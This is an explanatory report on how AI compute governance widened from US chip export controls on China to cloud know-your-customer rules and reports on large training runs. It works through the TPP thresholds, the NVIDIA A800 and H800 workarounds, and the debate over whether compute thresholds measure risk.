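# How Compute Governance Widened from Chip Exports to Cloud Access, Reporting and Audits

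## What compute governance is and where it can act

Compute governance means controlling computing power to influence who can build and run advanced AI. "Compute" is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, along with the chips and data centers that supply it. Some compute policies provide support, such as the subsidies the United States and the European Union give chip factories. Restrictions began in earnest in October 2022, when the United States limited sales of advanced chips to China. Over the next four years, governments extended the rules to rented computing and added reports on large training runs, disclosure laws and outside audits of AI developers.

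AI developers need compute to train a model and to run it. Training is the long calculation that turns a large amount of data into a working model. Running the model, or inference, means calculating an answer to each request. For the most capable models, both stages take thousands of specialized chips, wired together in data centers.

### Why chips attract regulators

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. The nineteen people who wrote it came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a number of universities, and they disagreed about which policies would be wise. Their case starts with growing demand. The compute used for notable AI systems had been doubling about every six months, and had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Chips improved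 far more slowly, with the computation that a dollar buys doubling only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, so the number of chips someone has gives some indication of what they can build.

Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. A cluster of tens of thousands of AI chips draws tens of megawatts of power and fills a building the size of several football fields. Its owner needs permits, a grid connection and heavy cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect clusters down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 data-center chips from the US company NVIDIA.

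Whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. While one customer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. Data and algorithms are different because anyone who has a copy can make another. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Chips are also easy to measure, since an official can count them and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for researchers' talent, the other scarce ingredient of AI.

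Control is practical because few companies make advanced chips and the equipment and memory they require. Only ASML of the Netherlands builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory itself. NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data-center graphics processor design when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A government with influence over a handful of firms therefore has influence over nearly the whole supply. However, Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that this concentration is ending, and that the more ambitious hardware controls may take about as long to develop and spread as the concentration will last.

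More is publicly known about who owns frontier AI chips than about which buildings house them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to specific companies, but it identified the facilities for only 15% of the stock. It looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so an intelligence agency could presumably do better. Of the 4.5 million chips not traced to a specific company, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unidentified owners.

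Finding a data center doesn't reveal what its computers are doing, because most large data centers hold general-purpose machines and many mix AI with other work. Controlling hardware also does little to control the use of a finished model. Serving millions of users takes an enormous number of chips, but a single copy may run on a few dozen, so a thief can use a stolen model without drawing attention. Compute governance therefore mainly affects large-scale training and mass-market services.

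### Measuring a chip and measuring a training run

The rules use two different measures, one for the activity and one for the hardware.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, treat the total as a rough guide to what the finished model can do, and the speed as a guide to what a cluster could train. Regulators write thresholds in both measures, which makes them easy to confuse. A cluster that sustains 10^20 FLOP per second takes a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to perform 10^26 FLOP.

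For export controls, the United States needed a number that describes a chip before anyone has switched it on. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, which writes and enforces those controls, defined one in a rule of October 2023. It is called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for the calculation D = A × B + C, which neural networks perform in vast numbers. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because each calculation counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The result normally equals the speed a manufacturer advertises. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by the bit length puts speeds at different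 levels of precision on one scale. BIS gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. In both cases its TPP is 4,800, which is the main threshold in the 2023 rule.

For the H100, NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. This figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the multiplications by zero. In a datasheet footnote, NVIDIA (2024) puts the speed without the shortcut at half. BIS counts only the speed without it, so the calculation is:

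1,979 × 8 = 15,832

That is more than three times the threshold. At 16 bits the H100 runs half as fast, at about 989.5 trillion operations per second, but its TPP is the same, since 989.5 × 16 is also 15,832. On the 64-bit arithmetic common in scientific simulation, the chip performs 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of only 4,288. BIS counts the highest value a chip can reach, so the lower 64-bit figure doesn't exempt the H100.

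The same specifications show how much hardware stands behind a legal threshold such as 10^26 FLOP. The number of chips a developer needs is:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds)

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a developer trains at 16 bits for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, with 40% utilization. Each H100 would perform 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 7.776 million, or about 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP, so reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 32,000 chips.

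The estimate of 32,000 chips would halve if the run took twice as long, or if it used 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization. Sastry and colleagues put the power draw of a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, 32,000 chips draw about 41 megawatts before cooling, well above the minimum that satellites can detect. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, needs a tenth of the chips and about 4 megawatts, which is below that minimum. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds fall, the search for hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail. If every chip in Epoch AI's count of the world's stock were an H100, the 32,000-chip run would occupy about one in 600 of them.

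A seller can calculate a chip's TPP from its specifications before shipping it. But a training run's FLOP total accumulates only as someone uses the chips, and the people who can know it are the developer and, to some extent, the data center's owner.

### Four points of control

A government can act when a chip is sold or when someone rents access to it. It can also collect reports from the chip's users and carry out inspections.

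Controls at the point of sale require an exporter to get a license before shipping chips to certain places or buyers. The burden falls on a few companies that already know what they are selling. But the license is a one-time decision, and once a chip has arrived, the seller has little control over who uses it or where it goes next.

Rental matters because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, most AI development takes place on chips that the developer doesn't own. Customers use hardware in a cloud provider's data center over a network, often from another country. This is called remote access, and the trade in raw computing capacity is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this market outside China. A government can require providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, like those in banking, to establish who the customer is, who owns it and what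 it intends to do. Unlike a chip seller, a provider can also cut a customer off halfway through a job. Much of the necessary information already exists because, as Ansari notes, providers record chip-hours and hardware types for billing. However, a customer who wants to avoid notice can split the work among several providers so that none of them sees all of it.

Some developers own their chips and use them domestically, so no export license or cloud provider is involved, but a government can still require them to report. Usually, a developer must disclose what it is training or what safety tests it has run if its training compute exceeds a threshold, measured in FLOP. Whether such thresholds pick out the dangerous models is disputed. Ansari examined the arrangements in the European Union, the United States and Britain and found that all of them relied on compute figures from the developers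 themselves, and none had an independent technical means of checking those figures.

Inspection ranges from independent audits, in which an outside body examines a company against a stated standard, to inspectors and tamper-proof cameras inside data centers. Researchers have also proposed rerunning parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. The methods that a treaty between rivals would need most, such as meters built into the chips, are also the least developed, according to Ansari.

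### The argument for widening

Many supporters of chip controls hold that control at the sale cannot work without the other three. Their reasoning has three premises:

- People who cannot buy a chip can rent one, or obtain one through a third party.
- Export rules do not reach a company that trains a model at home on chips it bought at home.
- A rule that nobody checks is weak.

On this view, a government that wants to govern advanced AI through chips must therefore also regulate chip rental, require reports and send inspectors.

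The premise about rental was well supported at the start. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that the US rules in place after October 2023 made it harder for Chinese companies to buy advanced chips for their subsidiaries abroad, but still let them rent such chips from cloud providers, including American ones. Diversion through third parties is harder to judge. Ansari observes that export controls alone include no means of detecting it, which shows that diversion is possible but not how common it is.

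Export rules, almost by definition, don't cover domestic use. A US company training a model in Texas is therefore a gap if the purpose is to guard against dangerous AI no matter who builds it, but not if the purpose is to slow a rival's armed forces. Advocates of wider control sometimes switch between these purposes without saying so, and the case for reporting requirements depends heavily on guarding against dangerous AI.

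Sastry and colleagues argue that rules need checking because a court can punish a violation only if someone knows it happened. Al Ramiah and colleagues go further, comparing their three kinds of control (limits in the hardware, tracing of chips and users, and legal restrictions) to the legs of a tripod, which falls if one is missing. But they are designing a worldwide mechanism to stop dangerous training runs altogether, which a single evasion could defeat. Export controls can do some good even if they are sometimes evaded, because they still raise a rival's costs, and a large company with a lot to lose may obey a rule that no one enforces.

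The premises show that control at the sale leaves gaps, but not that the gaps are large or that rental rules, reports and inspection would close them without too great a burden. Inspection also depends on control of the chip supply. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip is tracked from the factory to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, at the outset. Later sections test each of these points against the rules that governments have written since 2022.

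Each added point of control also gives someone new power. Licensing officials decide which countries and companies may buy chips. A cloud company that must vet its customers learns who they are and what they plan. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all own AI developers or have partnerships with them, so a customer may well be a competitor. An agency that collects reports on training runs holds commercial and strategic secrets that foreign spies would want. Auditors see information about companies that the public can't, and perhaps gain a say in what those companies release. Sastry and colleagues count the centralization of power among the main risks of compute governance. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, periodically reviewing the list of controlled technology, and adding procedural safeguards to every control.

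## 2022 to 2023: limits on chip sales to China

On October 7, 2022, BIS announced that exporters would need a license to send the most powerful AI chips to any buyer in China, and that it would normally refuse to grant one. Until then, BIS had relied largely on the Entity List, a register of organizations that need a license to receive American goods, to keep American processors out of Chinese supercomputers. For example, it added China's National University of Defense Technology to the list in 2015 because the university had used American parts to build two supercomputers that BIS believed were used for nuclear weapons work.

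The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the limits on weapons and human rights grounds in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, plan military operations and jam signals, and was using AI to monitor its citizens. BIS included civilian buyers because of "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, which makes it hard for a seller to tell where a product will end up. The agency expected about 1,700 more license applications a year.

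### What the 2022 rule controlled

A chip needed a license only if it met both of these conditions:

- Its processing speed, measured by an early version of TPP, was 4,800 or more.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, adding both directions together and leaving out traffic with memory chips.

The speed of these links matters because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging results, and slow links leave them idle. The condition was presumably meant to exempt chips that calculate quickly but work poorly in large groups.

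Under a separate end-use control, exporters needed a license for chips and computers bound for a supercomputer in China, including many that fell below the limits for single chips. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform at least 100 million billion 64-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 H100s would reach that speed. BIS could also send a company an "is-informed" letter telling it that particular shipments needed a license.

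Most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a rule limited to goods leaving the United States would have missed them. BIS reached them through the foreign direct product rule, which puts certain goods made abroad under US export law because American technology helped to make them. BIS had used such rules before, and in 2022 it wrote a new one for advanced chips. Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip and orders it from a Taiwanese factory. The factory needs a license from Washington if three things are true:

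- The chip is the direct product of specified American software or technology, or it comes from a plant whose major equipment is.
- The chip meets the performance limits.
- The factory knows that the chip is going to China, or into a product that is.

The rule can apply even if no American company takes part in the sale and the chip never enters the United States. BIS wrote a similar rule for parts used in Chinese supercomputers and another for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including several national supercomputing centers and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

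The rule also restricted chipmaking tools, because limits on buying chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could make the same ones. These restrictions covered factories in China that made processors with advanced transistors at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or comparably advanced memory chips. Exporters needed a license to send such a factory anything subject to US export law for use in making those chips. Americans also needed a license to provide certain help, such as shipping or servicing a machine, even if US export law didn't cover the machine. BIS would normally refuse licenses, but it said it would judge applications case by case if the factory belonged to a company from the United States or a close partner country.

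### The A800 and H800

The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by making a chip that missed one. NVIDIA's A100, its leading data-center chip before the H100, met both. In November 2022 NVIDIA introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing speed as the A100 but slower links. The H800, a similarly modified version of the H100, followed in March 2023.

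The A800 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its score for processing speed is:

312 × 16 = 4,992

Nvidia's A800 exceeds the October 2022 rule's processing performance threshold of 4,800, but its links to other processors carry only 400 GB/s, compared with 600 GB/s for the A100. Its ordinary connection to the rest of the server adds about 64 GB/s, for a total of 464 GB/s. That is below the rule's 600 GB/s threshold, so the A800 needed no license.

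The A800 had all of the A100's arithmetic speed and two-thirds of its link speed. The slower links reduced performance less when engineers could limit the traffic between chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's follow-up rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), reported that some chips the 2022 limits did not cover were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted chips.

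BIS released the follow-up rule on October 17, 2023, and most of it took effect a month later. It dropped link speed from the test and required a license for any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The A800, which the 2022 rule had allowed, has a TPP of 4,992, so it now needed a license.

| Chip | Links to other processors (GB/s) | TPP | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | License | License |
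| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | No license | License |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | License | License |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | No license | License |

### Performance density

With link speed gone, a seller could still have divided a powerful chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, for the buyer to put back to work together. To prevent this, BIS added a limit on performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

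A data-center chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 1,600 needed a license if its performance density, which is TPP divided by die area, was 5.92 or more. The die area included only silicon made with advanced, non-planar transistors.

The H100 has an area of about 814 square millimeters, which gives it a density of about 19. If NVIDIA cut the design into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of 3,958, under the 4,800 limit. But each piece would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19 and it would need a license. To bring the density below 5.92, NVIDIA would have to spread each piece over about 669 square millimeters, more than three times as much silicon, which would make small chips an expensive way around the TPP limit.

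Even that larger chip would still be subject to a notification rule. Exporters had to notify BIS before sending certain less powerful data-center chips to China, and the agency then had 25 days to decide whether to demand a license. The rule covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. A law firm called this band a "grey zone" in a summary on Mondaq. The most powerful gaming chips also needed notification, but BIS exempted ordinary consumer chips.

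The new limits were as clear to chip designers as the old ones. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 and a density just under 3.2 needed neither a license nor a notification. Neither the old limits nor the new ones counted how fast a chip reads its memory, which strongly affects how quickly a trained model can answer requests.

### Licenses beyond China

BIS cited press reports that Chinese companies were getting around the 2022 rule not only with redesigned chips but also by buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. It responded by widening the license requirement from China and Macau to more than 40 countries (43, according to the summary on Mondaq). Except for close US partners, who are exempt, these are countries that the United States lists because of concerns about national security or missile technology, or because they are under a US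 arms embargo. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are among the countries covered.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume denial of license applications for Macau and the 22 countries under an arms embargo, including China. It would generally presume approval for the other countries covered by the requirement. For those countries, the requirement was meant to give officials a better view of where chips were going, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*.

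BIS also began requiring exporters to get a license to send a controlled chip anywhere in the world if they knew it was destined for a company headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The same applied if the company's ultimate parent was headquartered there. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from continuing to train their models by setting up data centers abroad.

BIS described a warning sign for chip factories. If a customer from one of the listed countries ordered a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the factory had to treat the chip as probably restricted until the factory established otherwise. The warning sign matters because the foreign direct product rule depends on what the manufacturer knows, and a customer may not say what its chip can do.

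### Expectations and objections

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader goal than the one in the 2022 rule. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and should now keep "as large a lead as possible". A fixed limit suits this goal because buyers who can't get chips above 4,800 fall further behind each time chips improve elsewhere. One supporter who wrote to BIS expected such a gap to open and to put China under growing pressure to find ways around the controls.

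BIS received 43 public comments on the 2022 rule and published its replies without naming the commenters. One skeptic argued that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China, and that China could eventually make advanced chips itself, though slowly and at great cost. BIS agreed that some weapons don't need the best chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons do. The skeptic's point is serious if the aim is to weaken China's existing forces, but it matters less for Sullivan's aim of a large lead, since delay and expense are much of what a country seeking one would hope to impose.

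Other commenters worried that the controls would hurt American business. US companies reinvest revenue from China in research, so lost sales could also erode the American lead. Foreign manufacturers might remove American technology from their products to escape the foreign direct product rule, and one commenter said that Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials had already benefited significantly. BIS conceded that Chinese companies might take the sales that American companies lost. It had tried to choose products that China needed and could not make, and it promised to adjust the controls if China became able to make them. After one year, it was too early to tell how quickly that would happen.

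Commenters complained that few people could understand the rule, that foreign companies would break it by accident, and that others would give up lawful trade to be safe. They also wanted more consultation and more time to prepare. BIS denied that the rule was too complex, but it replaced the formula for processing speed after hearing that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation". It agreed that longer notice helps companies comply, and it delayed most of the 2023 rule by 30 days. But it said that six months' notice in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stock up on tools and parts.

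Critics also complained that the United States was acting alone, which could alienate its allies and leave their companies free to take over the business. By October 2023 this was less true of chipmaking tools, because Japan and the Netherlands had introduced their own restrictions. According to the interpretation in the Mondaq summary, BIS's new tool controls were an attempt to match them.

### What the rules left open

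The 2023 rule made it harder to get chips through third countries, but it still relied on the seller's knowledge at the time of the sale. A buyer could conceal its parent company or resell the chips after they arrived. Where BIS presumed approval, a license application gave officials a record of the declared buyer but did little to stop buyers who lied.

Rental remained open for a different reason. One commenter had pointed out that Chinese customers could move their computing to machines in other countries, possibly including the United States, and asked how this fitted with BIS's 2009 and 2011 opinions on cloud computing. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. It asked the public for suggestions, including on KYC checks.

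As written, the headquarters requirement applied to the company receiving the chips. A Chinese cloud provider could no longer buy H100s for a data center in Japan without a license, but a Japanese provider could buy them and rent them to the same Chinese customers. BIS returned to this gap in 2025 and again in a November 2026 rule.

The rules covered exports, and sales and transfers in foreign countries, but not computing inside the United States. A sale from one address in California to another therefore needed no license, even if the buyer's parent company was in Beijing. BIS also exempted "deemed exports" from the new license requirements for chips. A deemed export occurs when a foreign national receives controlled technology while in the United States.

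## 2021 to January 2025: first attempts to identify cloud customers and report large training runs

The rental gap that BIS left open in October 2023 follows from how American law defines an export. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine what needs a license to leave the country, apply to goods, software and technology that someone sends abroad or passes to a foreigner. When a customer in Shanghai rents chips in Virginia, the chips stay there and the customer receives only the results of a calculation.

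For four years, American officials tried to find out who was using rented chips, but they left that definition unchanged. In 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. President Biden added requirements that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large AI models and that American developers report their own training runs. Neither set of rules was final when Trump returned to office in January 2025, although BIS had surveyed some developers by then.

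### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

BIS set out its position on cloud computing years before Chinese companies began training language models in rented data centers. It used advisory opinions, which are letters explaining to an inquirer how the rules apply to particular facts. In the first, BIS (2009) concluded that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the EAR because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. If the provider also sent the customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions, it would be exporting those, but not the computing.

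The provider also did not count as the exporter of the customer's results. The customer gets the main benefit of sending the results abroad, but the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. This excludes a foreign customer, so on this reasoning results could leave the country without an exporter.

There was an exception for weapons. Americans need a license to perform a service, even one outside the EAR, if they know it will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowing" includes being aware of a high probability. But BIS also told the inquirer that providers need not ask a customer's nationality, and the inquirer had explained that providers cannot see which programs their customers run. Such a provider will rarely know enough for the exception to apply.

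BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software that customers use on a seller's server without downloading it. BIS found that this use did not export the software, even when the customer was a foreign government running restricted encryption programs. A lawyer's summary of the opinions concluded that they fully explained how software companies could serve customers abroad without export licenses (DeButts, 2014). BIS kept this position until November 2026, when it narrowed the exemption, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

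As a result, after October 2023 an American company needed a license to sell a single H100 to a buyer in Shanghai, but not to rent that buyer thousands of H100s located in Virginia.

### From hackers to AI training

Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. It responded to foreign hackers who were renting American servers to steal data and spy, then moving to new servers before investigators could catch up. Some rented through foreign resellers that did not record who their customers were. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of foreign customers.

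Its legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. In 2015, President Obama had declared one over cyberattacks. Under IEEPA, the government did not have to decide what counts as an export, but the law also tied the rules to foreigners and to cyberattacks.

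Commerce asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. It published a proposal more than two years later. By then, a different argument for identifying cloud customers had gained support.

In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government require companies that rent out compute for the most advanced AI to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. One reason they gave was that renting out compute allows finer control than selling chips, because a provider can limit how much computing a customer gets as well as cut it off. The KYC records might also give officials early warning of a sudden advance in someone's AI capabilities.

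Egan and Heim wanted the checks to apply only above a compute threshold, so that most developers would be exempt. Officials would revise the threshold as the technology changed. They also wanted other countries to adopt similar schemes, since a purely American one would lose its effect over time.

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. Among other things, it directed the Commerce Department to extend its unfinished cloud rule to AI by requiring providers to report foreign customers who trained a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". This wording kept the reporting requirement within the scope of the national emergency that was already the legal basis for the cloud rule.

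### What cloud companies would have had to do

Commerce published the combined proposal on January 29, 2024, as BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have covered any American company that rents out computing capacity, including resellers. Its definition of the service included free trials, proxy servers and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors.

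Every provider would have had to run a "customer identification program". From all customers, American or foreign, it would collect:

- a name and address
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the account.

The provider would then verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreign "beneficial owner", meaning a person who owns at least 25% of the customer or has substantial control over it. If a Chinese company rented through a shell company in Singapore, for example, the provider would have to look for the people behind the shell. BIS let each provider choose how to verify identities, as long as the method produced a reasonable belief about who the customer was. Providers would keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last active.

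American providers would also have to make their foreign resellers run such programs, and drop any that did not. Their foreign subsidiaries, however, did not count as American providers, because BIS agreed with commenters that including them would exceed the 2021 order. A subsidiary selling capacity from its own data center abroad might therefore have had no duty to check its customers, unless it was reselling its parent's service.

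The duty to report AI training applied to any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. The provider had 15 days to report after the transaction or after learning of it. "Knowledge" again included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not protect itself by refusing to look. The report would give the customer's identity, owners and payment details, and describe the training run:

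- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and finish dates
- the type of chip
- the security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- any serious security breach in the previous four years.

BIS gave examples of less obvious reportable cases. An American company might invest in a foreign AI developer and pay partly in credits for its own cloud. It would have to report the deal if it had reason to believe that the developer would use the credits to train a covered model. A training run that began below the technical limits would become reportable if changes during training were likely to take it over them. BIS had not yet set those limits, but said that it would publish them separately and that they might include an amount of training compute.

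### What Commerce could forbid

Two "special measures" would have let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or restrict cloud accounts, one for people in a particular foreign country and the other for a particular foreign person or company. Before using either, the Secretary would have had to investigate, consult the heads of the main security departments and consider the harm to American providers and legitimate business. A measure would have lapsed after a year unless the Secretary renewed it, and providers would have had at least 180 days to comply.

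The Secretary could impose a special measure only with evidence that people in the country, or the company concerned, were using or reselling American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. Training a powerful model was not sufficient grounds. If a Chinese developer had rented 50,000 H100s in Virginia to train an ordinary commercial model, the provider might have had to report the run, but this rule alone would not have let Commerce stop it.

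The proposal would thus have closed much less of the rental gap than a license requirement. But it would have shown officials how large the gap was, which they had no systematic way of knowing. Providers held the relevant information in their customer records, and BIS conceded that it could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were.

### The cloud provider as a regulator's intermediary

Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues (2024) described a larger role for these companies in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which appeared two months after the proposal. They argued that a government trying to regulate AI developers could work through the companies that rent them chips, and gave those companies four roles:

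- As securers, providers protect customers' models and their own data centers from theft and attack.
- As record keepers, they hold information about large customers and pass it to the government when the law requires.
- As verifiers, they check whether what a customer says about its computing is true.
- As enforcers, they refuse or withdraw service when a customer breaks the rules.

Much of this depends on how well a provider can tell what a customer is doing without reading its data. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued that providers can usually estimate how much compute a job has consumed, and whether it is training or inference, from information they already have. (A later section examines the methods and their limits.)

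Of the roles on this list, Commerce mainly wanted providers to keep records. Providers would also have verified customers' identities, but the proposal did not require them to test what customers said about their training runs. They would have enforced the rules against resellers that broke them, but against customers only after a special measure or a failed identity check.

Heim, Fist and colleagues recognized that a larger role for cloud providers would strain customers' privacy and commercial confidentiality. Moving from keeping records to verifying training runs also changes a provider's relationship with its customers. A bank sees the suspicious payments it reports in the course of its business, but a cloud company has to examine a training run for the government in order to verify it.

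### Reports from American developers

Another part of Executive Order 14110 covered training runs by American companies and runs on a company's own chips, both of which the cloud proposal left out. It required Commerce to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent dangerous uses.

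Until Commerce chose other limits, the order used these:

- For most models, a training run of more than 10^26 operations.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations.
- For a computing cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with fast connections between the machines.

The biological threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is a thousand times lower than the general one. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s, assuming 90 days of training at 16 bits and 40% utilization. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 32 chips, or four ordinary servers. A university laboratory could rent that many, and no satellite could find them, so the government would depend almost entirely on the developer to report the run.

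The cluster threshold sits at the other extreme. At the H100's 16-bit speed, reaching 10^20 takes:

10^20 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips

At 8-bit precision, about half as many H100s would meet the cluster threshold. The order did not specify a precision, so it was somewhat unclear how large a cluster had to be before its owner had to report it. In either case, the cluster is larger than a developer needs for a 10^26 run. At 40% utilization, 101,000 H100s would finish such a run in about 29 days, while a cluster a third of that size would take 90 days and fall below the cluster threshold. The training-run threshold therefore covered large runs on smaller clusters, while the cluster threshold let officials learn who had the hardware for very large runs before any began.

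BIS began collecting information before it had a permanent rule. On January 26, 2024, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September, it proposed requiring regular reports in the Federal Register (2024).

Under the September proposal, a company would email BIS each quarter if it had carried out a covered activity or planned one in the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would have to cover the training, who held the model's weights, how the company protected both, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. After its last covered activity, a company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

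BIS also proposed changing the definition of a cluster. The order counted machines in a single data center with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. The proposal raised the speed to 300 and dropped the single-data-center requirement, presumably because developers were starting to link several buildings. It kept the 10^26 threshold and left biological models for a separate survey.

Few companies would have been affected. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them rich technology firms, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It also noted that the order's training threshold was higher than the computing power used to train all or virtually all models then in use.

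| | Cloud proposal, January 2024 | Developer proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | American cloud providers, also passing on resellers' reports | American companies, and people in the United States |
| Whose activity | Foreign customers | Their own |
| What triggers a report | Training a model above limits to be set later | A run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 per second |
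| When | Within 15 days | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |
| Legal basis | IEEPA | Defense Production Act |
| Power to forbid | Accounts linked to cyberattacks | None |

### Were the thresholds measuring the right thing?

Both proposals relied on training compute as a sign of what a model can do. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who favor compute thresholds, accept that any fixed threshold goes out of date because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. They suggest that experts lower the threshold when a given level of performance takes less compute to reach. Executive Order 14110 allowed for this by telling Commerce to revise the thresholds, but did not specify how.

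A model can also become more capable after training, and a quarterly report on training runs would not cover that improvement. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe developers who get better answers by giving a model more computing time for each question, or by connecting it to tools and other models. In one of their examples, the small open model Qwen3-4B matched larger reasoning models once its users applied a new method of combining many attempts at an answer.

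Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, conclude that governments should supplement rules about models with others, including rules for the cloud. If they are right, the customer identification rules proposed in January 2024 may have been more durable than the AI reporting rules proposed with them, because identification would cover customers who run models as well as those who train them, while the reports would cover only training.

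### Objections and replies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, supported the aim of the cloud proposal but not the method. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), it warned that customers would have to hand over sensitive personal and business information in insecure forms, such as scans of paper identity documents, and that hackers might target the providers holding it. ITIF also doubted that the information would help much against attacks, because what investigators need depends on the attack.

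BIS had tried to limit the danger by dropping the idea of collecting national identification numbers, letting providers choose methods that did not involve documents, and requiring them to restrict access to the records. It also pointed out that other industries already have similar duties. But providers told the department that they normally ask only for an email address and a means of payment, so the proposal would have created large new stores of personal data, mostly about customers with no connection to advanced AI. Egan and Heim's threshold would have avoided that problem, but a rule aimed at hackers could not include a threshold, since a hacker may need only a single cheap server.

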